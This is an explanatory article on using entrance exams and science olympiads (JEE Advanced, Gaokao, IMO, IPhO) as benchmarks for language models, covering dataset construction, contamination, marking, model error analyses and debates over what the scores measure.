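# Entrance and olympiad exams as tests of language models

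## What these exams are and how their papers become test sets

An entrance exam tests school leavers on a fixed syllabus and ranks them for university places. An olympiad is a contest for the strongest school pupils, with few problems, long sittings and marks for full solutions. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also given these exam papers to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from enormous amounts of text to produce more text, including answers to questions. Researchers call any standard test of models a benchmark. An exam-derived benchmark combines questions from papers for human candidates with a rule for marking a model's answers.

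Much of the material comes from India's JEE Advanced, China's Gaokao, Korea's CSAT and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). These exams differ considerably in size, length and what earns a mark, and the differences carry over into the benchmarks.

### The exams

The Indian Institutes of Technology, twenty-three public universities for engineering and science, admit students through JEE Advanced. Indian candidates must first do well enough in an earlier exam, JEE Main. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Over 56,000 Qualify JEE (Advanced) 2026; Shubham Kumar Secures AIR 1* (2026), 179,694 people sat both papers of JEE Advanced on 17 May 2026, 56,880 of them qualified, and the top score was 330 out of 360. Only about one in three qualifiers eventually gets a seat, as Hindustan Times' *JEE Advanced 2026* (2026) reported, which works out at roughly one in ten of those who sat the exam.

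JEE (Advanced) has two compulsory papers, according to its *Information Brochure* (2026). Each lasts three hours and covers physics, chemistry and mathematics. Candidates work at a computer, with a pad for rough work, and may not bring their own calculator. To enter the main rank list, they need 10% of the marks in each subject and 35% overall (126 marks). Such a low threshold suggests that the papers are hard.

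Each subject carries 60 marks per paper, which is how the total comes to 360. The organisers' own question papers, JEE (Advanced) (2026) Paper 1 and JEE (Advanced) (2026) Paper 2, divide the mathematics marks like this:

| Question type | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct option of four | 4 questions | 4 questions | +3 | −1 |
| One or more correct options of four | 4 questions | 5 questions | +4; 1 to 3 for an incomplete but faultless selection | −1 |
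| Numerical value, no options | 4 questions | 5 questions, plus 4 at half marks | +4 (or +2) | 0 |
| Matching two lists | 4 questions | none | +4 | −1 |

Negative marking deducts marks for wrong answers, which makes guessing risky. The details change from year to year. The deduction for a wrong selection in a question with several correct options is one mark in 2026, down from two in the scheme researchers used in 2023.

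In one of the easier numerical questions in Paper 1, candidates must count the ways to give ten identical red pens and fourteen identical blue pens to four people so that each person gets six. Each person's red pens determine how many blue ones they get, so only the red pens need counting. There are 286 ways to split ten red pens among four people. In 80 of these, someone has more than six, so the answer is 206. The question has no answer options, so a candidate who forgets to subtract the 80 gets no warning of the mistake.

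China's Gaokao is the largest of these exams, with 12.9 million candidates in 2026 (Xinhua, *12.9 mln Chinese take 2026 college entrance exam to chase dreams*, 2026). It takes two to four days, depending on the candidate's subjects. In the national papers of 2010 to 2022, which researchers have used most, candidates took either a sciences set or a humanities set, each worth 750 points. Both sets included Chinese, English and mathematics. A large part of the 750 points goes to essays and other written answers that a person has to read.

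Korea's College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT, or Suneung) is a one-day set of mostly multiple-choice papers in Korean, mathematics, English, history and elective subjects. In *올해 수능에 N수생 20만명 몰렸다… 23년 만에 최대치*, 고 (2026) reported 551,864 applications for the 19 November 2026 sitting, about 196,000 of them from people retaking the exam. The Korea Herald's *Over half million students take Suneung amid AI cheating concerns* (2026) described a crackdown on smart devices and AI in the exam halls.

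The IMO is much smaller. Each country sends up to six pupils, who face six problems over two days, three in each sitting of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42, and a pupil can spend a whole sitting on one problem and earn only two points for it. The problems need no university mathematics, but contestants have to write proofs that a marker can check line by line, and a bare answer earns little or nothing.

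### The sets that researchers compare them with

Reports of models' exam scores often mention four other tests. GSM8K has about 8,500 short grade-school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. MATH has 12,500 problems from American school competitions, marked on the final answer alone. Researchers also use one of those competitions, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), as a test set in its own right. It has fifteen questions in three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it. MMLU uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to US history.

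When Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023) introduced JEEBench, a benchmark of JEE Advanced questions, in *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, they objected that problems like those in GSM8K repeatedly call on much the same few reasoning steps. Leading models also now score so near the maximum on GSM8K and MATH that the results no longer separate one model from another. This is called saturation, and it happens to exam papers too.

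### From exam paper to test set

Collecting the questions is the easy part when examiners publish them. Arora and colleagues collected 515 questions from the 2016 to 2023 papers in the official JEE Advanced archive. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built GAOKAO-Bench from the national Gaokao papers of 2010 to 2022, with 2,811 questions in nine subjects. Pooling years helps because a single year's exam is short. JEE Advanced has about a hundred questions and the IMO has six, so one mistake can noticeably change the score. The choice of years also matters. Arora and colleagues noted that the 2017 paper was easier than most and raised the average.

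A worse problem with old papers is that they have been on the web for years, often with worked solutions, and may be in a model's training data. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in the material used to train or tune a model. The simplest protection is to use a paper released after the model's training ended, but this works only until the next model. The JEE (Advanced) brochure scheduled the provisional answer keys for 25 May 2026, eight days after the exam, and the final keys for 1 June, after candidates could object. A careful builder of a test set waits for the final keys. If the organisers drop a faulty question, every candidate gets full marks for it, and the builder has to notice and remove it.

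Both teams then used software to convert the PDF files to LaTeX, a notation for writing formulas in plain characters, and checked the results by hand. The checking matters because automatic extraction can change the questions. In the 2026 Paper 1, it can turn the parabola y = x² into "y = x2". It can also put the instructions for the numerical section after the questions they govern, so that a script attaches them to a multiple-choice question instead. In Paper 2, some questions come in pairs under a shared introduction. If a script splits the file at the question numbers, the second question in a pair loses the description of the curves it is about. A model may then fail a question that differs from the one candidates faced.

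Most models of early 2023 could not take images, so when Arora and colleagues built JEEBench they removed every problem with a diagram in its description, about 40% of the total. The real exam splits its questions equally among the three subjects, but JEEBench has 236 in mathematics, 156 in chemistry and 123 in physics. The 2026 papers suggest that physics lost more questions because it relies more on figures. In Paper 1, each of the first four physics questions either refers to a figure or offers graphs as its options, while none of the sixteen mathematics questions has a figure. A JEEBench average therefore gives mathematics the most weight, and its physics questions are limited to those that can be put into words. Keeping the diagrams, which newer models can read, brings the benchmark closer to the exam, but a model may then answer wrongly because it misread a drawing.

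Builders must also decide what counts as an answer. JEEBench has four formats: one correct option, several correct options, a whole number, and a decimal number. Blind guessing earns a quarter of the marks on questions with one correct option, about 14% where several may be correct, and nothing on the numerical ones, so the mix of formats determines the score a model could get by guessing. GAOKAO-Bench keeps 1,030 questions that need a human marker alongside 1,781 that do not. Many other builders drop written answers because marking them is slow and expensive. This changes olympiad problems drastically, because the pupil's whole task was to write a proof, and a test that asks only for the final number gives no marks for one.

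Researchers send the model a prompt, the text it has to respond to, which usually holds the question and a note on the form of the answer. Small changes to the prompt affect scores. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, averaged 0.309 per question on JEEBench, and 0.350 when the sentence "Let's think step by step" was added. This is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its working before it answers. The leading models of 2026 are reasoning models, which their developers have trained, largely by rewarding right answers, to produce long working unprompted. Limits on response length also matter, because the working takes up space. Arora and colleagues capped each response at 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is tight for a hard problem.

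Models choose their words partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same question on different tries. Researchers can make use of this by sampling several answers. Under self-consistency, they take the most frequent one; with eight samples, GPT-4's average rose again, to 0.389. Under best-of-n, a person, another program or the model itself picks the best of n solutions to submit. This suits proofs, where no two attempts match closely enough for a vote. Exam candidates don't get eight attempts at a question, but they do try several approaches on scrap paper and hand in one, so it is not obvious how unfair the comparison is. A score from one attempt and a score from eight are different measurements, and headlines seldom include the number of attempts.

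The next step is to extract the answer from the model's response. Arora and colleagues did this by hand, recording no answer when the response was gibberish, had the wrong form, or rejected all the options. Zhang and colleagues used automatic pattern matching for the questions that needed no human marker. This is faster, but it can mark a correct answer wrong if its form is unexpected. They defended strictness about form by arguing that following instructions matters as much as knowledge. That may be true, but a low score could then reflect either a lack of knowledge or a failure to follow the required format.

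Last comes the marking. In JEEBench every question is worth one point, although in the exam some carry more marks than others. Where several options are correct, a model that picks two of three correct ones and nothing wrong gets half a point, in line with the exam's own part marks. The main results leave out negative marking. GAOKAO-Bench goes further and converts its results into a Gaokao total. For each subject, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the share of marks the model had earned by the marks on offer in a real paper, separately for machine-marked (obj) and human-marked (subj) questions, and added everything up:

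total = sum over subjects of (R_obj × M_obj + R_subj × M_subj)

Here R is the model's share of the marks and M is the marks available, and the values of M for one set of subjects add up to 750. The result looks like a candidate's score, but it combines thirteen years of questions that no candidate took as a single exam. It also depends on who marks the written answers. One version of GPT-4 got a humanities total of 480 when two teachers marked each one and their marks were averaged, and 523 when a newer model, GPT-4-turbo, marked the same answers.

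A total score can be converted to a percentile, the share of candidates who scored lower. A model at the 90th percentile did better than nine in ten candidates. A percentile means little unless the reader knows who the candidates were. Outscoring nine in ten of those who sat JEE Advanced is a much stronger result than outscoring nine in ten school leavers.

Researchers interpret these scores in three ways. Some consider them useful because the questions test knowledge and reasoning together, since a candidate must know the subject and carry a long argument through without a mistake. Others think a score is much less informative about a model than about a pupil, because the questions may have been in the model's training data and it may do badly on things people find easy. A third group thinks the exams have become too easy for models, since the leading models now get full or nearly full marks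 on many of the papers.

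## The case for exam questions: subject knowledge joined to long reasoning

Researchers who build test sets from exam papers argue that one exam question can test several abilities at once. The solver has to recall a principle that the wording may not mention, turn it into equations for the specific case, and finish the calculation without a mistake. Arora and colleagues mark these stages in the worked solutions they published with JEEBench, and they call turning a principle into equations grounding. They also say the questions need long-horizon reasoning, which here means a chain of dependent steps within one problem, where an early error spoils the answer, rather than a task that lasts hours or days.

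On this view, a model that can only recall facts or only calculate should fail these questions, because they require both finding the principle and doing the calculation. A good score would then be better evidence of ability than a good score on a quiz or a set of sums.

### A gas problem worked through

One physics question in JEEBench is about a gas in a cylinder with a piston, starting at a pressure of 10⁵ pascals and a volume of 0.001 cubic metres. The gas expands slowly, with no heat entering or leaving, until its volume is 0.008 cubic metres and its pressure is 1/32 of what it was. Throughout the expansion, P³V⁵ stays constant. Candidates must find how much heat the gas would take in if it went between the same two states in two steps, first expanding at its starting pressure and then dropping in pressure at a fixed volume.

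The wording gives no hint of what the slow expansion is for. Its use is to reveal the change in the gas's internal energy, the energy stored in the gas. Internal energy depends only on the state of the gas and not on how the gas got there, so the change is the same along both routes. The first law of thermodynamics then gives the heat:

Q = ΔU + W

Here Q is the heat the gas takes in, ΔU is the change in its internal energy, and W is the work it does pushing the piston.

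To find ΔU, the solver takes the cube root of P³V⁵, which shows that PV^(5/3) is also constant. When a gas expands slowly without exchanging heat, this exponent is the ratio of its two heat capacities, which physicists write as γ. The internal energy of an ideal gas is PV/(γ − 1), and with γ = 5/3 that comes to 1.5PV. The rest is arithmetic:

- PV starts at 10⁵ × 0.001 = 100 joules and ends at 3,125 × 0.008 = 25 joules.
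- ΔU = 1.5 × (25 − 100) = −112.5 joules.
- At constant pressure, W = 10⁵ × (0.008 − 0.001) = 700 joules. At constant volume the piston does not move, so the gas does no more work.
- Q = −112.5 + 700 = 587.5 joules.

The right option is therefore 588 J. The wrong options, 112 J, 294 J and 813 J, correspond to specific mistakes. A solver who stops at the internal energy and ignores the minus sign gets 112 J. A solver who gets the sign of ΔU wrong adds 112.5 to 700 and gets 813 J. The remaining option, 294 J, is half the right answer. Anyone who makes one of these mistakes finds the result on the list and has no reason to suspect it.

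By contrast, a grade-school problem of the kind in GSM8K requires no subject knowledge. For example, a farmer fills six crates with twelve apples each and then sells fifty apples; how many does she have left? Six times twelve is 72, and 72 minus 50 is 22. The wording gives every number and both operations in the order the solver needs them. A pupil who has never studied thermodynamics cannot start the gas problem, however careful they are with figures, and one who knows the first law by heart can still end up with 813 J.

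Length also makes a problem harder. Suppose a solver gets each step right 95% of the time and never notices a mistake. It will solve a two-step problem about 90% of the time, a seven-step problem 70% of the time, and a twenty-step problem only 36% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, because real solvers check their work and their mistakes tend to cluster. But they show why people who build test sets expect long problems to separate models that score about the same on short ones.

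### JEEBench in 2023

The scores Arora and colleagues reported are now out of date, but their study of GPT-4's mistakes is still useful because GPT-4 made so many.

To show that JEEBench was harder than existing sets, the JEEBench paper compared GPT-4's results on samples of 50 questions from JEEBench, MATH and the high-school science and mathematics sections of MMLU. GPT-4 solved over 80% of the MMLU questions, about 60% of the MATH questions and about 20% of the JEEBench mathematics questions. A score on 50 questions can easily be off by ten points, but the 40-point gap between MATH and JEEBench is too wide to be luck. The comparison with MMLU is less fair because random guessing scores higher on MMLU.

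GPT-4 may have done worse on JEEBench than on MATH because it had to know more mathematics, because the questions needed longer arguments, or both. Arora and colleagues say that JEEBench includes topics beyond those in MATH, such as calculus, differential equations, three-dimensional geometry and conic sections (ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas). MATH does have some conics and three-dimensional geometry, so calculus is the clearest difference. The size of the gap also depended on how researchers prompted the model. *OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024) cites a GPT-4 score of 84.3% on MATH with more elaborate prompting.

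GPT-4's overall averages, 0.309 for single answers and 0.389 for a vote over eight worked answers, hide large differences between subjects and between types of question:

| Questions | Number | Blind guessing | GPT-4 | GPT-4, vote over eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 156 | 0.108 | 0.423 | 0.463 |
| Physics | 123 | 0.103 | 0.352 | 0.449 |
| Mathematics | 236 | 0.105 | 0.212 | 0.308 |
| One correct option | 110 | 0.250 | 0.455 | 0.618 |
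| One or more correct options | 186 | 0.144 | 0.383 | 0.410 |
| Whole number | 82 | 0 | 0.207 | 0.293 |
| Decimal number | 137 | 0 | 0.153 | 0.234 |

GPT-4 did twice as well in chemistry as in mathematics. The mix of question types does not explain the gap, since blind guessing earns almost the same score in all three subjects. Arora and colleagues suggested that the mathematics questions need the most complex reasoning and the chemistry questions the least. This would fit their argument, but they had no separate measure of complexity to test it.

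Voting across eight attempts removes slips that vary from one attempt to the next, but it cannot supply a principle that the model misses every time. The vote gained GPT-4 about 0.04 points per question beyond what it gained from writing out its working, so most of its failures were not occasional slips.

Arora and colleagues then read GPT-4's working on 100 randomly chosen questions and recorded the first error they noticed in each answer. They found no error in 20. The other 80 break down as follows:

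- **Conceptual errors (34).** GPT-4 failed to find the right concept or fact. In one question, candidates have to count the values of x at which an integral equals 2x − 1. GPT-4 differentiated both sides, which is valid only if the two sides are equal everywhere, and concluded that there were no such values. There is one.
- **Computation errors (30).** The concepts and equations were right, but GPT-4 made a mistake in the algebra or arithmetic. In a circuit problem it added 5/3, 5/4 and 5/12 and got 20/12 instead of 40/12.
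- **Grounding errors (15).** GPT-4 had the right concept but applied it wrongly. When it counted the electrons left over on a bromine atom with five bonds, it charged the atom for both electrons in each bond. This left the atom with minus three electrons.
- **Misreading (1).** GPT-4 misunderstood the question.

These counts understate how hard calculation was for GPT-4, because an answer that had already gone wrong over a concept could not count as a computation error. If the stages come in order, as is roughly true, GPT-4 had the right reading and concepts in 65 of the 100 answers, and the right equations in 50. It then made a calculation mistake in 30 of those 50. So GPT-4 failed to find the concepts about a third of the time, but when it reached the calculation it failed more than half the time. This is the strongest support in the paper for the claim that the questions test more than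 knowledge.

When Arora and colleagues gave a slightly later version of GPT-4 a calculator, with functions for the four basic operations, its average score fell from 0.303 to 0.274. The model sometimes called functions that did not exist, and most of its computation errors were in rearranging symbols, which a calculator cannot do. Adding a worked example to the prompt also lowered the average, from 0.350 to about 0.29.

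GPT-4 also could not reliably check its own work. Arora and colleagues gave a second copy of GPT-4 each question with the first copy's solution, and told it to find and correct any errors. Of the 80 faulty solutions, it passed 46 as correct. In 25 it found an error but did not fix it, in seven it wrongly changed a step that had been right, and it repaired only two. It also spoiled one of the 20 sound solutions. The average score over the whole set fell from 0.350 to 0.339. GPT-4 was quite close to the imaginary solver who never notices a mistake, and long calculations are especially hard for such a solver.

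### Entrance papers and olympiads

Time limits explain much of the difference between the two kinds of exam. Candidates in Paper 1 of JEE Advanced 2026 had under four minutes per question, while IMO contestants have an average of ninety minutes. An entrance paper can therefore cover a broad syllabus, but its questions can only require chains of reasoning of moderate length. An olympiad covers less material and gives contestants time to invent an approach they haven't been taught.

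Entrance and competition exams differ in concept coverage, the range of topics and principles that a test set calls on. He and colleagues' OlympiadBench sorts competition mathematics into the four fields of algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It sorts entrance-exam mathematics into about a dozen, including derivatives, conic sections, probability and complex numbers. In physics it uses the same five fields for both kinds of exam, so the difference in breadth is mainly in mathematics.

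About two thirds of OlympiadBench's 8,476 problems are at entrance-exam level, despite the benchmark's name. The best model in 2024, GPT-4V (the version of GPT-4 that could read images), averaged 17.97%, with 21.70% in mathematics and 10.74% in physics. He et al. left the 1,748 proof problems out of this average because no program could mark them reliably. The average therefore measures how often GPT-4V got the final answer right, in many cases on entrance-level questions, and gives little evidence of whether it could invent a proof.

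*HiPhO* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) stayed closer to real olympiads, using 360 problems from 13 physics exam papers set in 2024 and 2025. A separate model marked the answers, following the official marking schemes for the seven papers that had them. A right final answer earned full marks, and a wrong one could still earn marks for correct steps. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the gold-medal mark on every paper except the 2025 European Physics Olympiad. Five months later, *P1-VL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached gold on all 13, with an average of 42.7 marks out of 52.9.

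Scores on the newest exams are higher still. In *ScienceArena*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models the theory exam from the July 2026 International Physics Olympiad (IPhO). Six, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 29.75 out of 30. On the 2026 chemistry olympiad, the best models scored about 55 out of 60. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) describes a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro that got full marks on the previous year's physics theory exam in all five attempts. But Google released that model after the exam, so its training data may have included the problems.

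The models did much worse on the 2025 European Physics Olympiad, where the best of the fourteen scored 23.6 out of 30. GLM-5.1 scored 29.75 on the 2026 IPhO but only 8.2 on the European paper. The European contest is known for short questions that leave the approach open, while IPhO problems guide the pupil through many small parts. This would fit the idea that models are weaker at inventing a method than at following one. Missing figures could also explain the low scores, since Yu and colleagues noted that the European paper had optics problems that depend on figures, and Zhao and colleagues gave the models only the text.

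Results on a much larger set seem to differ. *PhysElite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collects 11,586 problems from the practice material of prize-winning Chinese physics contestants. In the results, published that August, the best model, Grok-4.2, got only 33.7% of the answers right, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 28.1%. Other trained contestants reached 48.5%, counting the best of two or three different students' attempts at each problem.

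Models get nearly everything right on the IPhO but only a third right on contestants' homework, partly because the two are marked differently. On the IPhO, a model that gets the last part of a problem wrong keeps the marks for the earlier parts, while on PhysElite an answer counts only if every part is right. When Xu and colleagues graded the individual steps instead, Grok-4.2's score rose to 47.6 out of 100. The models tested on PhysElite were also older, and several of them, including Claude Opus 4.6, ran without extended thinking. Xu and colleagues also suggest that developers train models heavily on official olympiad problems, so everyday practice problems are less familiar to them. All of these probably contribute, but the results do not show how much each one matters. Neither the 99% nor the 34% should be taken as the level of current models in olympiad physics.

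### How long the reasoning is

Builders of these sets often call the reasoning long without measuring it. Arora et al. relied on worked examples and GPT-4's low scores. Low scores don't show that the reasoning is long, because an obscure one-step question would produce them too. The gas problem takes about seven steps, depending on how one counts. He et al. describe GSM8K questions as taking up to eight steps of basic arithmetic, so by step count alone the gas problem could go into a grade-school set.

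Counting tokens is an easier way to measure the length of reasoning, and He and colleagues did this for OlympiadBench. Its written solutions average 347 tokens, or perhaps 250 words, and the longest has 4,223 tokens. But the count depends on the writer as much as on the problem. An expert can write "by conservation of energy" without explaining further, while a reasoning model may try several approaches before settling on one. Luo and colleagues allowed up to 80,000 tokens per response when training their physics models.

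Zhao and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They gave four models multi-part problems from four olympiad exams and had each model solve the whole problem in a single response. They also had each model answer the same problems one part at a time, with its earlier answers still in view. Answering part by part gave the higher score in all 16 comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 242.4 to 302.1 marks out of 320 on the 2025 Chinese physics olympiad, but GPT-5.5 gained less than half a mark out of 60 on the 2025 international chemistry olympiad.

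The models needed the same physics and chemistry both ways, so the difference must come from managing a long problem, though it may not come from the length of the argument itself. A model that answers in parts can also spend more effort on each part and is less likely to skip one. Nobody corrected the models between parts, so a wrong early answer could still spoil the later ones. Zhao and colleagues saw this happen often in physics, where a poor approximation or a badly defined variable at the start carried through to the end.

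Results on PhysElite suggest that models more often start a problem wrongly than make a mistake late in a long calculation. Xu and colleagues had other models split each response into steps and grade every step. Claude Opus 4.6 made its first error at step 2.48 on average, and the weaker open models made theirs at around step 1.4. Failures only at the last step were rare, at no more than 7.8% for any model. The exact figures mean little, because the size of a step depends on how the grader divides up the response, but errors would tend to come later if length were the main difficulty.

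In PhysElite, too, longer problems were not reliably harder for the models tested. Human experts rated the difficulty of problems that came without a rating, partly by the length of the solution and the number of tokens a model needed. Yet most models did worse on the medium problems than on the hard ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to training on competition problems, which would help with hard questions in a familiar style.

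### Separating knowledge from reasoning

*ARB* (Sawada, Paleka and colleagues, 2023) shows that what a model knows is harder to separate from how well it reasons than the error types in JEEBench suggest. It tested GPT-4 on more advanced material, including problems from PhD qualifying exams and practice papers for medical school admission and the American bar exam. GPT-4 did well on the multiple-choice questions in law and medicine but badly on mathematics and physics questions with numerical or symbolic answers.

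Unlike Arora and colleagues, Sawada and colleagues recorded several kinds of error in the same answer. In numerical mathematics questions, 25% of GPT-4's answers took a wrong approach, 88% contained a false inference or an invented fact, and 48% contained an arithmetic mistake. In numerical physics questions, 80% took a wrong approach and only 6% contained an arithmetic mistake. They also noticed that GPT-4 tended to make false simplifications when its approach could not work, because the prompt required it to give a final answer. An apparent computation error may therefore result from a conceptual one, and this may be true of some of the 30 computation errors in JEEBench.

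A better method is to give the model something it may lack and see whether its score changes. Xu and colleagues did this in two ways:

- **Written hints.** They gave six models a hint about the solution along with the problem. The share of right answers barely moved, with changes between −0.5 and +0.3 percentage points.
- **Python.** They let Claude Opus 4.6 run code, including software for algebra, on a sample of 400 problems. Its share of right answers rose by 15 percentage points.

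Xu and colleagues sorted 100 of Claude Opus 4.6's wrong answers and found that in about two thirds of them the model had misread the physical situation, used the wrong law or misjudged the geometry. Only about a quarter were mistakes in algebra or arithmetic. This does not fit well with the results above, which taken alone suggest that the model knew enough physics but made mistakes in its algebra. Since the model got roughly 72% of all the problems wrong, algebra and arithmetic mistakes account for about 17 percentage points, and Python would have had to remove nearly all of them to produce a gain of 15 points. However, the sample leaned towards numerical answers and equations, where code helps most. A model can also use code to test whether its equations make sense, so some of the gain may have come from better grounding.

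The hints may have failed because they left out what the models were missing, or because the models already knew the principle but could not apply it, which is a grounding problem. Zhao and colleagues describe an example of this grounding problem in a chemistry question from the 2025 olympiad. Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised a well-known type of reaction and explained it fluently, but then put the groups of atoms in the wrong places and got 0 out of 15 for that step. Across the chemistry papers, models earned 78.4% of the marks in physical chemistry but only 34.7% in stereochemistry, which is about how atoms are arranged in space.

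Optics is similar, since the solver has to work out where the light goes before any formula is useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 55% of the marks for optics in HiPhO and 89% for thermodynamics. In PhysElite, too, models failed at the first step most often in optics problems and least often in thermodynamics problems.

Some of this may come from misreading images rather than poor reasoning, because optics and stereochemistry both rely on drawings. Zhao and colleagues tested this on twelve questions that depend on an image. Models averaged 72.75% with the image, 71.73% with a careful description in words, and 49.85% with neither. They needed the information in the image, but on average they did almost as well when it was given as text. Chemistry was a partial exception, where models scored about five points higher with the image than with the description.

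The builders' argument is therefore strongest on grounding. To see that internal energy links the two routes in the gas problem, a solver needs to know some physics and reason about this particular gas, and no one has found a clean way to score the two separately. The claim that the reasoning is long has less support. Models do better when someone divides a long problem into parts, but many of their mistakes come in the first few steps, before length can matter much.

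## Two cases against reading much into the scores

Some critics accept that exam questions test knowledge and reasoning in people, but doubt that a model's score supports the same conclusions as a person's. Others don't object to the exams themselves but think they have become too easy for the best models. These objections are independent, since a test can have either flaw without the other.

### From a mark to a conclusion

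An Indian Institute of Technology does not admit students for their skill at sharing out red and blue pens. It wants to know how they will cope with an engineering degree, and it gets from the mark to that conclusion in three steps:

1. A high mark suggests that the student has mastered the syllabus, including topics that did not come up.
2. Mastery of a hard syllabus suggests a more general ability to learn and solve problems.
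3. That ability suggests that the student will do well later, at university and at work.

These steps are reasonable for people because human abilities tend to go together, so pupils who are good at physics are usually good at mathematics and much else. Exam conditions also help, because candidates sit the paper once, alone and without notes.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers say it measures. The measurement theorist Michael Kane argues that validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score, not to the test itself, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies his account to machine learning. The same exam can therefore be valid for choosing students and invalid for judging a chatbot. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) describes Kane's method as checking each inference that leads from a score to a conclusion.

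Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving models human tests to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. Test makers choose and adjust their questions by studying how a particular population answers them, so a score has its usual meaning only within that population. This limit applies to people too, which is why young children are not given the SAT, an American university admissions test. Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score as a measurement of a human trait without first showing that the test measures the same thing in models.

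### How each step can fail for a model

An exam mark can show how well a person knows the syllabus because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will reveal the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) defines a keystone as a minimal set of questions that a person can get entirely right only by understanding the concept correctly. Exams work on people because good exam questions form keystones. But a model that misunderstands a concept in a way people don't may still answer every keystone question correctly. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

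They tested for it by asking seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the time to write or edit an example of it. When judging whether a given example fitted the concept, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing.

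This is a good reason not to trust definitions, but it is weaker evidence against exams like JEE Advanced, which rarely ask for definitions and instead require the solver to apply the principle, as in the gas problem. The models in the experiment are also old now.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe a simpler gap between an exam and its subject. AIME does not allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle, and a good score does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers. The gas problem similarly uses an eightfold increase in volume because 8^(5/3) is exactly 32, which makes the pressure easy to work out by hand. A pupil who can solve it could presumably manage a less convenient volume with a calculator. A model that can run code could too, so this gap matters most for models working without tools.

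Researchers also test models without the standard conditions of an exam hall. They choose the prompt, the number of attempts and whether the model may run code, and the model's training data may include an old exam paper.

Some evidence supports inferring general ability from performance on a syllabus. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. A reasoning test and a knowledge test often ranked the models as similarly as two tests of the same kind did, which would be unexpected if reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities in models. A single ability score for each model also predicted its answers on both kinds of test about as well as two separate scores did. Models that are strong in reasoning therefore tend to be strong in knowledge too, much as people are.

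It is less clear why benchmarks agree. Sühr and colleagues point out that it may be because they all reflect a model's size and the amount of its training data. Some of the agreement may also come from the way researchers score the tests. In a subset of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that a shared answer format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did.

A bigger problem is that agreement about rankings reveals nothing about levels. One model may beat another both at thermodynamics and at planning a week's work, while both are far worse at planning than any student with their physics marks. To carry conclusions over from students to models, researchers would need what Sühr and colleagues call measurement invariance. They start from a standard model of a test score:

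X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here X_i is the score on question i, ξ is the ability the test is meant to measure, α_i is the question's baseline, λ_i is how strongly the score depends on the ability, and ε_i is random noise. Invariance means that people and models with the same ξ have the same chance of getting each score. Suppose a question about a difficult integral has a large λ among pupils because only strong pupils can solve it. If every model knows that integral from textbooks, λ is near zero for models, and the question raises their marks without measuring their ability.

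Sühr and colleagues work through an example with a personality questionnaire. They show how one could test an exam for invariance, but they don't show that exams fail such a test.

Universities can check the last step, from ability to later performance, by comparing admitted students' results with their entrance marks, although they can't do this for the applicants they turn away. A person's pass also implies things that the exam does not test. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) notes that doctors sit their board exams at the end of medical school, so a pass comes with years of training. A model can pass without that training. It can also do well on a bar exam and still invent cases. Sühr and colleagues give the example of three lawyers in Wyoming whom a judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented, though one incident doesn't show how common the problem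 is.

Many benchmark papers give no evidence that their benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, of which 38.2% took material from human exams or other existing sources. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any such evidence, and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

### The narrower claim

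The best reply to the validity critics is the narrower claim that a mark still shows what a model can do on that syllabus, whatever it implies about general ability or later work. Mancoridis and colleagues accept this themselves, saying that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of questions from AP exams, which American pupils take for university credit, should get about 95% on another such sample. Bean and colleagues similarly consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics but less clearly so for "logical reasoning". *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) likewise presents its scores as a record of performance, not of underlying competence.

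Even the narrow claim needs care, because next year's exam is not a random sample of this year's questions. GLM-5.1, for instance, did almost perfectly on one physics olympiad and badly on another, though missing figures may explain part of the drop. But the narrow claim is all that matters to someone who wants a model to answer exam questions. The critics have shown that hardly anyone has checked the broader conclusions, but not that those conclusions are false. The lack of checking is a good reason to distrust headlines about models "passing" an exam.

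### Exams that the best models have outgrown

Exam marks are of little use for comparing models once all the models get the same mark. The clearest example is MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the INSAIT institute in Sofia. It began in 2025 by testing models on mathematics contests within hours or days of their taking place, before the questions could get into training data.

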